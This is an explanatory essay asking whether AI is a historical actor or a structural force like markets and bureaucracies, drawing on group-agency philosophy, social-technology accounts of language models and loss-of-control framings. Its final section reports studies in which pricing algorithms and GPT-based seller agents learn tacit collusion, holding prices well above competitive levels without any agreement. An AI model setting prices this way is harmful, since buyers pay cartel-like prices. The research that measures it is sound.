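# Can AI Be an Actor in History, or Only a Force Like the Market?

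## What makes something an actor in history rather than a force

Historians and sociologists have two broad ways of explaining events. They can point to a historical actor, which is a person, group or system whose own aims and choices help explain why events went as they did. Or they can point to a structural force, which is a pressure, such as competition or prices, that shapes what many actors do but has no aims itself. For example, a general who orders a retreat is an actor, while a rise in the price of bread that brings crowds into the streets is a force, even though every person in the crowd has aims.

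People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the course of history disagree about where it belongs in this scheme. Some describe a takeover, in which AIs seize power against human wishes. Others describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI replaces them there, without any seizure of power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls AI an agent, while other scholars group it with the market and the bureaucracy. The disagreement is partly about the facts of AI and partly about what "actor" means, a question sociologists and philosophers worked on long before chatbots existed.

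### A bank run and a finance minister

On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in the north of England, had asked for and received emergency support from the Bank of England, the country's central bank. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* of January 2008 describes long queues outside branches on the Friday, a collapsed website, jammed phone lines, and the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. By the Monday, depositors had withdrawn about $4 billion, roughly 8 per cent of the bank's deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain tries to head off bank run*. That day Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, announced that the government would guarantee the deposits, and the run ended.

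The run on Northern Rock was a force. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can repay the first customers who ask but not all of them at once. Anyone who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first, even if the bank's loans are sound, and if enough people do so, the expectation comes true. Nobody in the queue needed to want the bank to fail. *Northern Rock*, a commentary from the British research institute NIESR, describes the depositors' judgment as sensible. If other people had had their savings at stake, a queue would very probably still have formed.

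Darling's announcement was one person's decision, but his own aims may explain little about it. The National Audit Office (2009), which audits British government spending, concluded that the Treasury "had no choice" but to guarantee deposits once the run was under way. If that is right, almost any chancellor would have made the same announcement. Earlier choices mattered more. The House of Commons Treasury Committee put most of the blame on the bank's directors, for a reckless business model that relied too heavily on wholesale funding, which is money from other financial institutions and investors rather than ordinary savers. Other British banks faced the same frozen credit markets that summer without a run. The committee also found that senior officials had not planned ahead for a guarantee, and an earlier one might have prevented a weekend of queues.

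The committee compared 2007 with May 1866, when the Bank of England refused to support the failing finance house Overend, Gurney & Co. A run on London's banks began the next day, and within three weeks as many as ten banks had suspended payments. In 2007 the Bank lent, and the run stayed at one institution. Too much else differs between the two years for this to prove anything about the lending, but a claim about actors needs this sort of comparison, which examines what happens when a different decision is made under similar pressure.

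Most events mix actors and forces in this way, and social theory offers an explanation. The historian William Sewell (1992), in *A Theory of Structure*, took structure to be the tendency of patterns of relations to reproduce themselves, even when the people involved do not notice or want them. The sociologist Anthony Giddens offered a better picture than the usual one, in which structures are both the medium and the outcome of what people do, and enable people as well as constrain them. Darling could stop a run by speaking because a state that could raise taxes stood behind the words, and every depositor who joined the queue gave the next one a reason to join it. Sewell complained that social scientists instead treat structures as fixed, like the girders of a building, with human action as a skin on top. For Sewell, an agent is someone with some control over the social relations around them,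 and the degree of control varies enormously. In Sewell's example, the presidents of Chad and Russia hold the same office, but Russia's can do much more to shape what the world does about the environment.

"Agency" can also become an empty word. In *What LLMs mean for "Agency"*, the historian Henry Snow describes how historians of slavery reacted against accounts in which coercion left enslaved people no part in events. They looked for agency and found it everywhere. Snow objects that if having agency means only that people remained human and did things, then saying they had it is always true and of no use. An actor has to make some difference to how things turn out.

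### What an agent needs, and how a company can be one

Philosophers do not require an agent to have a human mind. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit, sets three conditions for agency, and neither consciousness nor a brain is among them. An agent has representations of how things are, aims for how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those aims, in a way that fits its representations. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and walks there meets all three conditions.

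An observer cannot inspect these states directly, so the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed testing whether we can predict a thing's behavior well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This works for a person or a complex animal, but we can predict a volcano better with physics. Dennett thought that passing the test is all there is to being an agent, whereas List counts it as good evidence that the three conditions hold.

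In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, estimating what each possible action is worth, choosing, planning over time, learning from error, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and settles on a reef has a little of this, as does a robot vacuum cleaner, but a grain of sand that the current carries along the same path has none. To be a historical actor, an agent also needs enough power, or a good enough position, to affect events.

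List and Pettit hold that a company can meet the three conditions. They define a group agent as a collective organised so that it has aims and makes decisions not reducible to any one member's. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as having goals and beliefs. If those explanations are indispensable, List argues, we have provisional reason to think that the goals and beliefs are real. Not every crowd is a group agent. Pedestrians on a street are not one, and in List's view neither are workers on strike, because the individuals still make the decisions. The queue at Northern Rock was not a group agent either.

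List and Pettit use results about voting to answer the objection that a company's aims are just shorthand for those of its directors. Suppose a board of three will build a factory only if demand is growing and the loan is affordable.

| | Is demand growing? | Is the loan affordable? | Build the factory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
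| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both reasons for building the factory and then votes against building it. A board that wants a coherent policy therefore cannot follow the majority on every question. It might vote on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, in which case the company builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose. The decision then comes from the company's procedure as much as from anyone's opinion, which is how a company can hold a position without having a mind. List describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware.

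Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, disputes that group agents are real, and Sewell declined to call firms agents in the same sense as people. This dispute matters less for explaining history than it might seem, because if a company is only a convenient fiction, its choices belong to the people inside it, and a historian can name them as the actors instead. That fallback is weaker with AI because, as List points out, a company consists of people, whereas people typically only design an AI system and start it running.

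### AI agents, their copies, and four questions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Many current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which developers connect to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In Chai and Railton's example, an agent buying a cinema ticket might check the listings, read reviews, consider what the user has liked before and pay, without instructions for any of those steps. The user still sets the end goal. Chai and Railton think this is true of most AI agents for now, and that the agents' freedom lies in choosing sub-goals and plans.

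Unlike any human actor, a trained model is a file of numbers, so its owner can run thousands of copies at once, on different tasks for different people. The copies share dispositions because they share the numbers, but they may have different tasks and memories, and may not know about one another. Depending on what the copies do, they might amount to one actor, thousands of actors, or something more like a habit that has spread through a population. Developers also build systems in which specialised agents divide up work and exchange messages, and such a team could in principle be a group agent.

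Snow doubts that AI is much of an actor. Language models can look like agents, Snow argues, but are almost entirely structure, because they project patterns from what people have already written and keep no running memory of their own. The point about memory is dated. Chai and Railton, who updated their paper in July 2026, list memory and continual adaptation among the components of most modern AI agents. The point about origins is harder to dismiss, since a model's dispositions do come from human text and its developer's training, though human dispositions also have outside sources.

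Four questions follow from all this.

One test of whether a system is an actor is whether it holds aims that last beyond one task. An agent that buys a ticket and then halts has an aim for only a few minutes, while a company can keep pursuing profit after everyone who works there has died. Only a lasting aim lets a historian trace a long series of events to one source. An AI's lasting aim could be stored in a memory file, set by a very long assignment, or come from a disposition that training gave to every copy.

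One test of whether something is an actor is whether the outcome would have differed if its aims had been different but the incentives around it had stayed the same. The answer is no for the depositors at Northern Rock, probably no for Darling, and probably yes for the directors. This test matters most because a system can meet every philosophical condition for agency and still change nothing. For example, a firm that refuses on principle to cut costs may lose its customers to a competitor that is willing to.

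Adaptation is a sign of an actor when one system, faced with opposition, keeps pursuing the same goal by different means. Planning and learning show most clearly when someone blocks the way. Markets seem to adapt as well, since a tax on one trade route shifts goods to another, but that shift comes from many traders who each adjust for reasons of their own.

People can often identify an actor, bargain with it or hold it to account. Nobody could negotiate with the run on Northern Rock, but a company has an address, assets and often a licence that a regulator can withdraw. Even so, accountability can fail. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap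 and expects AI systems to produce more of them. An actor that people cannot identify, bargain with or hold to account does not become a force, since a conspirator in hiding is still an actor, but people have fewer ways of dealing with it.

The four answers can conflict, and the evidence rarely bears on all of them. For example, investigators may quickly establish who owned a system but never learn whether it had an aim that lasted beyond its task.

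### What people can no longer do

Human agency is people's ability, alone or together, to set goals and affect what happens. People exercise collective human agency through elections, unions or public bodies. Whether an AI is an actor does not determine whether people keep this ability. They may keep it alongside a powerful actor, such as a loyal civil service, or lose it to a force that has no aims.

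*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people can do, whereas most writing on loss of control concerns an AI that its overseers cannot constrain. Under this definition, people are in control when they can set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably achieve them. Achieving the goals must also require some action, so humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens reliably without anyone doing anything.

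Chin and colleagues then name four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And the parts of the system they rely on must work towards the same goals. This last requirement concerns alignment, which is how far a system, such as an AI or an institution, does what people want.

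A failure in any of these can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake AI-generated evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. Judges and editors in that position can no longer do their work reliably, even though no AI is running the court or the journal. On this view, humans' inability to do such work matters more than AI's capabilities.

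Chin and colleagues' definition is so wide that it covers both an overwhelmed journal and the end of human government, and they accept that losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time. The term needs finer distinctions. They draw one by insisting that control is always relative to someone and to some level. In September 2007, no depositor could stop the run on Northern Rock, but the government could. Cases are easier to compare under a narrower definition, in which loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system or the institutions they depend on. This excludes failures that somebody can still put right. It keeps Chin and colleagues' main point, because people may become unable to correct a court, a market or a ministry even when no AI is in command of it.

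## AI as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies

The most developed case that AI is not an actor is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), published in *Science* by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that the large models behind chatbots and image generators are not intelligent agents, and that making them bigger will not turn them into agents. They call the models a cultural technology because, like writing or print, the models change how information passes from one person to another. They also call them a social technology, meaning a way of organising relations among people at scale, and put them in the same class as markets, ministries and elections.

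The claim is about what kind of technology the models are, and it leaves open how much they will change society. Steam and electricity transformed societies without being social technologies in this sense, while Wikipedia is a new cultural technology whose effects may be modest. The four scholars' standard example is a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter. On their account, the applicant is dealing, through the chatbot, with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data, and with the workers the developer paid to rate the model's answers. Researchers with access to a model and its training text can estimate how much each document influenced a given answer.

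### How a summary takes sides

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, explain the mechanism behind this claim. They start from the argument of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, that people cannot take in enough of the world to find the best choice and so settle for one that is good enough. People rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call coarse-grainings, simplified summaries that keep a few features of a situation and drop the rest. Even macaques use them. Their signals of submission give the troop a rough shared record of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight.

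Villagers can manage with gossip, but millions of strangers need the summaries that markets and states produce. A price lets a baker buy flour without knowing anything about the harvest. Census categories let officials plan for people they will never meet. Gross domestic product and election results are also summaries of this kind.

Every such summary loses information that nobody can recover from the summary alone, and sometimes the lost information matters. Farrell and colleagues point to central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. Market prices also leave out the harm from carbon emissions unless a state adds it through a tax.

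The losses also favour some groups over others. Farrell and Shalizi take their example from the historian William Cronon's work on nineteenth-century Chicago. Grain could not be traded nationally while every buyer had to inspect every load, so it was sorted into a few broad grades. Buyers then knew roughly what they were getting, which benefited honest buyers and sellers. But the owners of grain elevators, who bought grain from farmers and kept it in tall storehouses, gained an extra advantage.

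Suppose, for example, that a load of grain is graded No. 1 if at least 90 per cent of it is clean and No. 2 otherwise, and that No. 1 sells for $1.00 a bushel and No. 2 for 90 cents. One farmer brings 1,000 bushels that are 97 per cent clean and gets $1,000. Another brings 1,000 bushels that are 86 per cent clean and gets $900. The elevator owner pours both loads into one bin. The mixture is 91.5 per cent clean, so all 2,000 bushels sell as No. 1 for $2,000, and the owner makes $100 from the mixing alone. Neither farmer can claim any of it, because the grades recorded only whether each load was at least 90 per cent clean.

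Farmers suspected theft, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and whose bias was hard to explain. The grades had no aims, and it mattered little who the owners were, because any owner seeking profit would have mixed grain. But people had to set the boundaries between grades and allow the mixing, and different rules would have moved the $100 to the farmers. A social technology can favour one group without having aims, while the people who write its rules remain actors.

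### A language model as a summary of writing

In the first stage of training, a language model estimates how probable each possible next word is in a passage of human text. The training program compares the estimate with the actual next word and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model estimates these probabilities well. It is far too small to store the text it learned from, so it has to treat many different passages as similar and predict from what usually follows passages of that kind.

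Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes a chatbot's answer as a sample from this estimate. The model produces the kind of text that tends to follow passages like the prompt. Shalizi thinks the closest thing to such a model is a library's card catalogue, which also connects people with the work of other minds, and considers the worry that models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences about as sensible as nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

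The model's summary misses some things, as a grade of wheat does. Training favours good performance on average, so the model does best in situations that are common in the text and worst in rare or new ones. *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) calls the result mechanised tradition, meaning access to the formulas and conventions that people have built up over centuries. Small, unwritten, secretive or offline traditions fare badly.

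The critic William Cullerne Bown objects that a language model is nothing like a market, which reduces everything to one number. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, replies that bureaucracies produce classification schemes that, like language models, people can use for many tasks. The reply succeeds, but it implies that language models are much more like filing systems than prices.

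### What happens when AI enters an office

Offices, markets and elections already rely on their own summaries, and Farrell and Shalizi ask what happens when language models interact with these institutions. Their main example is government bureaucracy.

Farrell and Shalizi reject the view that a bureaucracy is just a chain of command in which each layer garbles the leader's order. If that view were right, AI agents could carry out the order exactly, and most of the layers could go. They see versions of it in a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who imagine a single vast AI system completing every task of an office but also warn that the state could become less intelligible and people less free. Similar thinking helped inspire DOGE, the Trump administration's project to cut back the federal government. A person close to DOGE told one of the two scholars that firing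 expert staff was no problem for national security, because AI with general human abilities would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

Farrell and Shalizi answer that carrying out orders is only part of what officials do. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Those goals have no common measure, so a machine has nothing to maximise until somebody makes a political decision about how much each one counts. Officials at every level make such decisions as they work, largely by adjusting to one another.

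This is a good argument against the idea that AI could take the politics out of government, but a weaker one for the claim that officials would choose better than AI. Farrell and Shalizi note that a language model can balance goals on request, but that there is no general way to measure how well it did. There is no general way to measure how well officials do it either, though with an official there is a person who can answer for the choice.

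Their point about unusual cases applies more directly to the models. An official can use an unforeseen case to rethink what the policy means, while a classifying program applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Similarly, a model can sort thousands of public comments on a proposed regulation into themes, but the most valuable comment may fit none of them.

AI also would not free rulers from relying on their subordinates for information. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate them. If the leaders turn to reports from a language model, officials can have their staff write documents designed to influence what the model reports. In Maoist China, exaggerated harvest statistics led the central authorities to take the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

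Farrell and Shalizi also expect benefits. A language model can translate between the jargons of different armed services, or connect paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida. They tentatively bet that language models will give the people at the top of a bureaucracy less control than promoters hope for and critics fear.

The people at the bottom have a different problem. Nobody knows exactly what a model leaves out, so those it harms may be unable to explain what it is doing to them, just as the farmers around Chicago struggled to explain the effect of grading. This weakens human agency, because people need to sense what is going on before they can decide what to do about it, and it is hard to demand a change without being able to describe what is wrong.

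### Why they call it a category error

Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as developing into self-motivated agents. It would be like attributing desires to a library. Farrell and colleagues had defended this view in 2025 by arguing that people and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and invent new goals. Markets, catalogues and language models transmit and organise what such creatures produce. On this argument, a larger model summarises that material better but does not become an agent.

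Shalizi states the conclusion most bluntly, saying that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even the sort of goal a thermostat has. If a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent.

Many people see an agent in AI. Farrell, in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, explains this by drawing on the anthropologist Scott Atran, who thinks that natural selection made people quick to detect agents because predators and prey mattered so much. People therefore see faces in clouds and gods behind thunder, and software that talks sets off the same reaction. This explains why people would believe in AI agents even if there were none, but it does not show that there are none, since the same reaction also detects real predators.

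If AI belongs with markets and bureaucracies, people have already lived for about two centuries with the loss of agency it threatens. Farrell describes these older systems as vast machineries incapable of caring whether they crush the powerless. A weaver whose trade disappears has nobody to appeal to, because no one decided to end it. Farrell quotes a 2010 passage in which Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have an implacable drive to expand, choosing the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human. These systems also let millions of strangers cooperate.

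Farrell and colleagues also expect the harm to be uneven, with power shifting towards those who can make full use of the models and away from those who supply the data or have the models used on them. Theorists of gradual disempowerment fear that humanity as a whole will lose influence, whereas Farrell and colleagues see a struggle among people that some will win.

People have also learned to restrain social technologies, with libel law for print, securities regulators for markets, and deposit insurance for banking. Deposit insurance is a standing version of the guarantee that ended the run on Northern Rock. Farrell and colleagues stress that people had to work for these restraints over a long time and keep revising them.

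### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also deny that AI is best seen as an independent actor, but they start from how technologies spread. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal without being like a separate species. They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it.

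Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between inventing a method, building something useful with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. A laboratory might improve a method within months, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to find a safe application, retrain its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. Air traffic control still relies in many places on technology from the middle of the last century. An AI that improved its own design would face the same limits, because they lie outside its design.

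Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions decide how far AI spreads, and that people and organisations keep control of it through means such as auditing and monitoring. In their view, more and more human work would consist of controlling AI. They are therefore far more hopeful about human agency than Farrell and Shalizi, although both pairs deny that AI is an agent with plans of its own. Farrell complains that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sweeping social consequences but have few specific arguments about what those will be.

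Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption has done poorly in software. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, in a passage reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that coding agents basically didn't work before December 2025 and basically had worked since, and that this was already upending how programmers work. The software case doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect adoption to be slowest in dangerous and heavily regulated uses, and programmers don't need a regulator's approval to try a new tool. But it does show that particular institutions set the limits on adoption and can lift them. According to Farrell and Shalizi, DOGE used language models for open-ended government tasks within months, often with very bad results.

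Much therefore depends on whether institutions are free to go slowly. A hospital or firm that audits its AI carefully may fall behind a rival that does not. If that happens often enough, institutions will still set the pace together, but no single institution will choose it. Competition would then be the structural force, and the prescription in *AI as Normal Technology* would need a way to restrain competition.

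### Models that learn from results

The comparison with a library catalogue fits the first stage of training best. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, AI companies began in 2024 to spend a growing share of their training budgets on later stages, many of which use reinforcement learning. Suppose a model tries a hundred times to repair a faulty program, and an automatic test checks each attempt. If seven attempts pass, the training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in those seven. It rewards those steps because they worked, even if people have rarely or never written anything like them.

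Shalizi concedes in a footnote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's ratings, aims at a different distribution from that of the training text. This weakens the claim that a model simply reproduces the patterns of human text. Shalizi had already written in working notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), that a more constructive person would work out where the library analogy breaks down.

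One of the four scholars behind the *Science* article later co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which offers evidence on the question from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, conduct something like a debate in which several points of view question and check one another. When researchers amplified the debate, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but the behavior increased when researchers rewarded models only for correct answers.

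The finding offers some support to both sides. Debate is a human form, and the models presumably picked it up from human writing, as one would expect from the social technology account. But they came to use it more because it brought rewards. Karpathy credited the newer coding agents with "long-term coherence and tenacity". Unlike a card catalogue, these agents can run a program, read the error message and try another repair.

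Farrell describes one way to account for such facts, from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues. They see a language model as holding all the characters in human writing and playing whichever one the conversation calls for. Reinforcement learning and hidden instructions help keep the model in the part of the helpful assistant. On this view, a chatbot has no true self that it could reveal when it suddenly talks like a villain.

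For explaining events, though, it may matter little whether an AI has an aim or only plays a character that has one. If the character persists through thousands of steps and can change code or move money, knowing its aim will help an observer predict what happens, which was Dennett's test for an agent. Farrell grants that on Shanahan's view the models can animate a whole body of culture for agentic purposes, with some weirdness and limits.

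Farrell and Shalizi reply more directly that language models are not optimizers. An optimizer adjusts a model's numbers during training, but that does not make the model an optimizer. They add, citing Alexander Hägele and colleagues, that the models increasingly become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. The distinction is sound, since a racing bicycle is the product of much optimization and has no goals, but it does not settle whether the models are agents. People as Simon describes them are agents, even though they settle for what is good enough instead of optimizing. A system can meet List's three conditions for agency even if it does so clumsily.

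The messiness matters more for whether an AI holds one aim long enough for anyone to trace a series of events back to it. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from model to model. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues allowed that an artificial agent was possible in principle but judged every existing attempt very far from human capacities. That judgment now holds up less well than their argument that a model is a lossy summary of human writing. A model that has learned from results still starts out as such a summary, and it may keep the blind spots that no reward has corrected, but the description leaves out a growing part of what the model does.

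Timaite and Castelle defend this view without relying on the models' limitations. Drawing on sociology, they deny that agency is purely a property of an individual. A coding agent, for instance, gets things done partly because a company has given it a task, a budget and access to its computers. The same is true of the presidents in Sewell's example, whose power comes from the state and from everyone who obeys them, yet historians still treat presidents as actors.

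### Markets contain firms

The comparison with markets shows at most that AI as a whole is not an actor. Individual AI systems could still be actors, since a market has no aims but is full of firms that do. A history of the Chicago grain trade that left out the elevator owners, for example, would explain very little.

Farrell and colleagues note that people treat markets and states as if they were agents, and that companies can even have a kind of legal personhood. They take this as a sign of how hard people find it to think about large systems without turning them into characters in a story. But a company, unlike a market, has a procedure for reaching decisions that its members then carry out, which is why List and Pettit count it as a group agent. The stock of human writing inside a language model also lacks such a procedure, though a team of AI agents with a shared task and a way of settling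 disagreements might have one.

Evans has moved in this direction since 2025. In March 2026, Evans and colleagues wrote of "composite actors" that combine people and AI, and observed that a corporation or state already acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control. AI agents can now copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and combine the results. Evans and colleagues still reject the idea of a single giant mind, and expect billions of people and many more AI agents to form something that grows like a city. Farrell and Shalizi kept to the older position in their May 2026 essay, writing that markets, bureaucracies and existing AI all lack anything one could reasonably call intentionality.

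The influence of any actors inside the new social technology depends partly on the roles that institutions give them. Evans and colleagues think that correcting AI systems one at a time, as a parent corrects a child, cannot work for billions of agents, so they propose institutions with defined roles. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are roles with known duties, whoever fills them. In a perfect version of such a system, replacing one AI agent with another that had different aims would change almost nothing, so the agents would not be historical actors even though they met the philosophers' conditions for agency.

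Real institutions are looser than that. Litigants, for example, try to get their cases before sympathetic judges. Evans and colleagues therefore want some AI systems to check others, working alongside people in the institutions. A labor department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments of an AI in the executive branch. Otherwise, they warn, the American securities regulator will be relying on business school graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion among trading platforms that use AI.

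## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Many firms let software set their prices. Experiments and one large study of petrol stations suggest that pricing programs can settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to and without exchanging messages. Economists call this tacit collusion. Buyers pay more, as they do under an ordinary cartel, but investigators have no meeting or email to find because the sellers never agreed on a price.

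### Why a price cut can stop paying

Suppose two shops sell similar products. Each earns 50 a day if both charge a high price and 30 a day if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns 70 that day, but its later earnings depend on how the rival responds.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold the high price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| One undercuts, the rival never reacts | 70 | 70 | 70 | 210 |
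| One undercuts, the rival retaliates for two days | 70 | 30 | 30 | 130 |

A seller that undercuts its rival earns 70 that day instead of 50, but then earns only 30 a day while the rival retaliates by charging the low price. If the rival does this for two days before going back up, the seller ends up 20 worse off than if it had kept its price high. One day of retaliation would not be enough to deter undercutting, because the seller would break even.

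Whether a shop undercuts also depends on its patience. The undercutter gains 20 today and loses 20 on each of the next two days. If a shop values each day's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous day's, holding the price is worth more to it only when *d* + *d*² is more than 1, which means *d* above about 0.62. A shop that badly needs cash today will undercut, but two patient shops can keep the price high without speaking, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

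### Programs that learned to retaliate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs could find such an arrangement by trial and error. They put two programs in a simulated market with 15 possible prices and gave them no information about the market beforehand.

The programs used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates how much profit, now and later, will follow from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices in the previous period. Fifteen prices make 225 pairs and so 3,375 entries. At first the program picks prices at random, and over time it increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. After each period it corrects one entry:

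new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next period)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α, which sets how much one new result counts, was 0.15. The weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95.

With the two shops' figures and that δ, earning 50 a day for ever is worth 1,000. Undercutting once, suffering two days of retaliation and then returning to the high price is worth about 983. Suppose a program wrongly values undercutting at 1,010 but its other estimates are right. Each time it undercuts, that estimate moves 15 per cent of the way towards 983, falling to about 1,006, then 1,002, then just under 1,000. The program then holds the high price, although its formula contains no term for a cartel or a punishment.

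Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive level and 100 per cent is what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Across the settings they tried, pairs of programs averaged between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main experiment they averaged 85 per cent, which for the two shops would mean 47 a day each. The average fell to 64 per cent with three programs and 56 per cent with four. In early experiments with human sellers, groups of three rarely colluded tacitly and groups of four almost never did.

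Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to retaliate by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period. High prices alone would not have proved this, since the programs might just have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The other program cut its own price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both were back at the old price within five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of the time, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, priced close to the competitive level, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profit.

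Learning was very slow, taking 850,000 periods on average in a mid-range setting, or about eight years at five minutes a period. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the programs learned behaviour that was largely specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit figure fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss.

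Critics also doubt that the retaliation is real or that other software would learn it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that programs can end up with high prices because they explored too little. Firms could fix that mistake by buying better software, but high prices that rest on retaliation would survive the upgrade. The forced price cuts are good evidence of retaliation in Calvano and colleagues' market, but they don't show how common it is elsewhere.

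Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, matched seven standard learning methods against one another in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest price allowed. Calvano and colleagues' programs still made more than 77 per cent of the possible gain when the two products were identical, so the type of market does not explain why the two studies' results differ. Much seems to depend on the learning method, which firms seldom disclose.

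### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns became widely available in 2017. German rules require stations to disclose their prices, which provided the study's data and let each station's software see rivals' prices.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing. They looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks fell in mid-2017.

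Stations that buy software may differ from others in other ways, such as having a manager who is already raising prices. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted, since a head office may subsidise software for reasons unrelated to local trade. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the team (Clark and Ershov, 2023), reports that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on this method. The margin is the gap between a station's price and its costs, so the price per litre rose by a much smaller percentage.

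Stations with no local competitor saw no measurable rise in margins after adopting pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should have helped lone stations too. After every station in a market had adopted, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise, a pattern consistent with retaliation.

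The study's main gap is that nobody knows which software the stations used. If neighbouring stations bought from the same supplier, the supplier's program may have coordinated their prices, which is different from separate programs learning to retaliate. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can raise prices without a long training period in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods, in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation, retaliation or that the rival was also a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level of about 1.47.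 When Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price of 1.93.

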